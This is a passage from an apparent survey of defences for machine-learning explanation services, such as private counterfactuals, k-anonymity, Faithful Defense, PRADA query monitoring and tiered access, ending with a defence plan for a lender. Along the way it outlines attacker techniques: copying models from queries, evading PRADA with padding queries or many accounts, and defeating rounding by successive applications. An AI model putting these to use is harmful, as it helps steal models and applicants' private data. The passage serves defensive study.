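Ezzeddine and colleagues applied differentially private training to a neural network that generates counterfactuals. Their attacker knew nothing about the training data, so it sent random records to the target model and trained a copy on the answers. On a dataset about borrowers in financial difficulty, the copy agreed with the target model 83% to 87% of the time after 50 to 200 queries with ordinary counterfactuals, and 60% to 75% of the time with private ones. Over the full range of up to 1,000 queries, private counterfactuals led to 60% to 83% agreement, close to the 57% to 79% that the attacker reached without any counterfactuals.

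This protection made the counterfactuals less effective. On the same dataset, ordinary counterfactuals raised the probability of the desired outcome by an average of 24 percentage points, and private ones by 12. On a set of card transactions, the gain fell from 70 points to 45. A refused borrower who followed a private counterfactual might well be refused again.

The private counterfactuals also required smaller changes. The paper treats this as a further loss of quality, although by its own definition smaller changes are better. Many private counterfactuals probably stop before they reach the decision boundary, which would explain all these results. The researchers measured quality on random records, so the results don't show how useful the advice would be to real applicants.

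Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, consider services that return real people's records as counterfactuals. Someone who knows a neighbour's age and postcode might recognise the neighbour's record and learn their income. To prevent this, the researchers make each counterfactual k-anonymous, meaning it fits at least k people. A loan applicant might then see "aged 35 to 40, earning £45,000 to £50,000" instead of one borrower's exact details.

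A broader description may include people whom the model would refuse, so Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure called pureness to check whether the explanation is still valid. They found that anonymising only the explanations preserved their quality better than anonymising the whole dataset. But k-anonymity doesn't hide a fact that all k people share, such as a missed payment, and someone copying the model can still use the income range to estimate where the boundary is.

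### True rules that reveal less

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method for models made of rules. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $5,000. If it tells a 20-year-old applicant this rule, an attacker learns its decision for everyone with such an income. Faithful Defense might instead explain that the lender refuses people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is also true, but it covers fewer people. The method adds the conditions that shrink the group most, up to a set explanation length, and reuses an earlier explanation whenever one fits.

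The researchers tested the defence on three credit datasets, with attackers who could make 2,000 queries. On two of them, the attackers' copies of the model were usually less accurate than when the lender released its actual rules, and sometimes little better than copies made without explanations. The benefit was smaller on the third dataset. The explanations never contradicted the model on the test data, whereas LIME's rules for refusals wrongly covered 3% to 20% of the applicants the model would approve.

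But the applicant in this example may think that turning 21 would help. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could have split its income rule into one rule for people aged 20 or younger and another for everyone else, without changing any decisions. The explanation would then be accurate, because it would be one of the lender's actual rules, but the applicant still wouldn't learn that only income matters. The explanation could also cause legal trouble in the United States, where lenders must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, because age wasn't one of those reasons.

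### Protecting the prediction but not the explanation

MemGuard defends against membership inference by slightly altering the probabilities a model returns. Liu and colleagues tested it against their attack, which uses explanations to decide which parts of an image to change. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 across four kinds of explanation, because MemGuard left the explanations unprotected. A lender would make a similar mistake if it rounded its credit scores but released exact SHAP values and the base value, which add up to the unrounded score.

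Rounding predicted probabilities does little to prevent copying, even when the service releases no explanations. In a test in *ES Attack* (2020), it lowered the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-10 model from 80.79% to 80.31%. Some defences change the probabilities more but keep the most likely answer the same. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that these offer almost no protection against an attacker who trains a copy on that answer alone.

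### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service can limit how many queries each customer makes, or look for suspicious patterns in those queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) takes the second approach. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one that got the same answer. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers often make new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount, which produces an unusual number of similar distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances from a customer, it tests how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

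On a model for handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model for traffic signs, a setting that produced no false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four but raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent several pictures of the same sign as it approached.

An attacker can hide from PRADA by adding harmless queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes three to ten extra queries for every query in the attack. Other attacks avoid detection without the extra queries. In a test reported in *ES Attack*, PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 artificial images, and *D-ADD* lists several other copying methods that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting.

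Explanations make monitoring harder because attackers need fewer queries. Some of the counterfactual attacks on linear models and random forests would finish before the PRADA detector had enough data to start. An attacker can also spread 400 queries across ten accounts, so that each sends only 40. Aïvodji and colleagues make both points about counterfactual attacks, according to Oksuz and colleagues' survey.

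A query limit can't stop an attack that needs only the counterfactuals a company has already released. Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, inferred membership from a set of counterfactuals without access to the model that produced them.

Limiting the number of explanations per account works best when new accounts are hard to open. If a lender checks every applicant's identity and gives each person two explanations a month, collecting 400 in a month takes 200 people. If it offers a free online calculator that explains invented applications, the same limit is easy to evade.

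### Controlling who gets an explanation, how detailed it is and when

Under tiered access, each recipient gets only the detail they need. An auditor might get gradients while an applicant gets a short list of reasons. This protects the model without making the auditor's explanations less accurate, but it fails if someone at a higher tier leaks them. It also doesn't stop an attacker from deriving explanations from the predictions.

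Coarser explanations reveal less per query. In the loan example, the lender could round the required income of £45,000 up to the next £10,000 and say that £50,000 would have been enough. An attacker who took £50,000 as the exact threshold would calculate a pass mark of 610 instead of 600. But they could send more applications with gradually larger debts until the answer jumped to £60,000. They would then know that the required income for that application was just over £50,000, and could calculate the pass mark from that. Rounding therefore works much better with a limit on queries. It can also mislead honest applicants. For example, someone who gets a raise to £46,000 might not reapply because the letter said £50,000.

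Delaying explanations slows attackers who need each answer before they can choose their next query. With a one-day delay, a search with 20 successive steps takes 20 days. A delay hardly affects an attack like that of Aïvodji and colleagues, in which the attacker can send every query at once. It might suit a researcher studying a car's past journeys, but a safety driver needs the explanation in time to take over.

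Companies also have to protect explanations they have already produced. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encrypting stored reports, restricting and logging access to them, and limiting how long the company keeps them. These measures guard against theft of a customer's Shapley values, which neither private training nor a query limit prevents. They can't protect a report that the customer posts online, and deleting reports early may leave the customer or a regulator without evidence in a later dispute.

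### Protecting policy summaries

There is very little evidence about how to protect policy summaries. None of the defences Oksuz and colleagues list is meant for them. A developer could leave the most critical states out of a published summary, or make the agent less vulnerable in those states.

In the earlier example with three states, an attacker could do by far the most damage in state B. Leaving B out of the summary helps only until the attacker finds it some other way. Suppose the developer instead trains the agent to be more cautious in B, so that its best action there is worth 9 instead of 10 and its worst is worth 6 instead of 1. An attacker who knows about B can then take away only 3 instead of 9. But the agent gets 1 less each time it passes through B without being attacked, so the training may not be worthwhile if attacks are very rare.

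Hiding critical states also removes the information that makes a summary useful. For example, a driver needs to know that a car handles sharp bends badly so they can take over before one. Hiding these states also doesn't stop an attacker who can find them without a summary. Making the agent more robust helps against such an attacker too.

The evidence that developers can use explanations to make agents more resistant to attack is limited. xSRL's safety shield reduced the damage from an attack, but in a test that favoured it. Cheng and colleagues improved agents by retraining them from critical steps onwards, but measured their ordinary win rates rather than resistance to attack.

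Until there are better tests, a developer could give the full summary to auditors and fix the weaknesses it reveals before publishing a shorter version. The public version could describe the remaining dangers in words, such as "may lose control on wet bends", without the exact states and values. This would warn users while giving attackers less help with timing, although attackers would still learn where to start looking.

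### Choosing defences for a lender

A lender's explanation service has several kinds of user, so it needs a combination of these defences. The table shows one reasonable arrangement.

| Recipient | What the lender provides | Main protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Main reasons and one rounded counterfactual | Explanations only for real applications, with identity checks | A group pools its letters to copy the model |
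| Loan officer | Feature scores for assigned cases | Access logs and a deletion date | A stolen report reveals an applicant's data |
| Auditor | Gradients and test tools on the lender's premises | Named accounts, logged queries and a contract | A dishonest auditor copies the model |
| Developer | The model, training data and influence scores | Restricted internal access | An insider steals them |
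| Public | Error rates for large groups | No explanations of individual decisions | Critics can't check individual cases |

The letter to the applicant might explain that their existing debts and income counted most against them, and that an income of £50,000 would have been enough. The lender should calculate this counterfactual using only features it can verify, such as income, and without copying a past borrower's record. If the applicant submits the same details again, the lender should repeat its earlier answer.

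Adding random noise to these letters would be a poor choice because it could give similar applicants different advice, and Yan and colleagues' test suggests it might not prevent copying. Faithful Defense would reveal less about the model, but its extra conditions could mislead applicants about why the lender refused them.

Loan officers need exact scores to notice a mistake, so the lender should protect the scores as carefully as it protects the applications, rather than make the scores less precise.

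The lender should run membership-inference attacks on its own model before deciding whether to train it privately, because the amount leaked varied widely between datasets in the experiments. If the attacks work, the lender can first try to reduce memorisation, though Luo and colleagues found that dropout, a common way of doing so, generally made it easier to recover applicants' data from Shapley values. If the lender then turns to DP-SGD, it should count how many creditworthy people the less accurate model would refuse.
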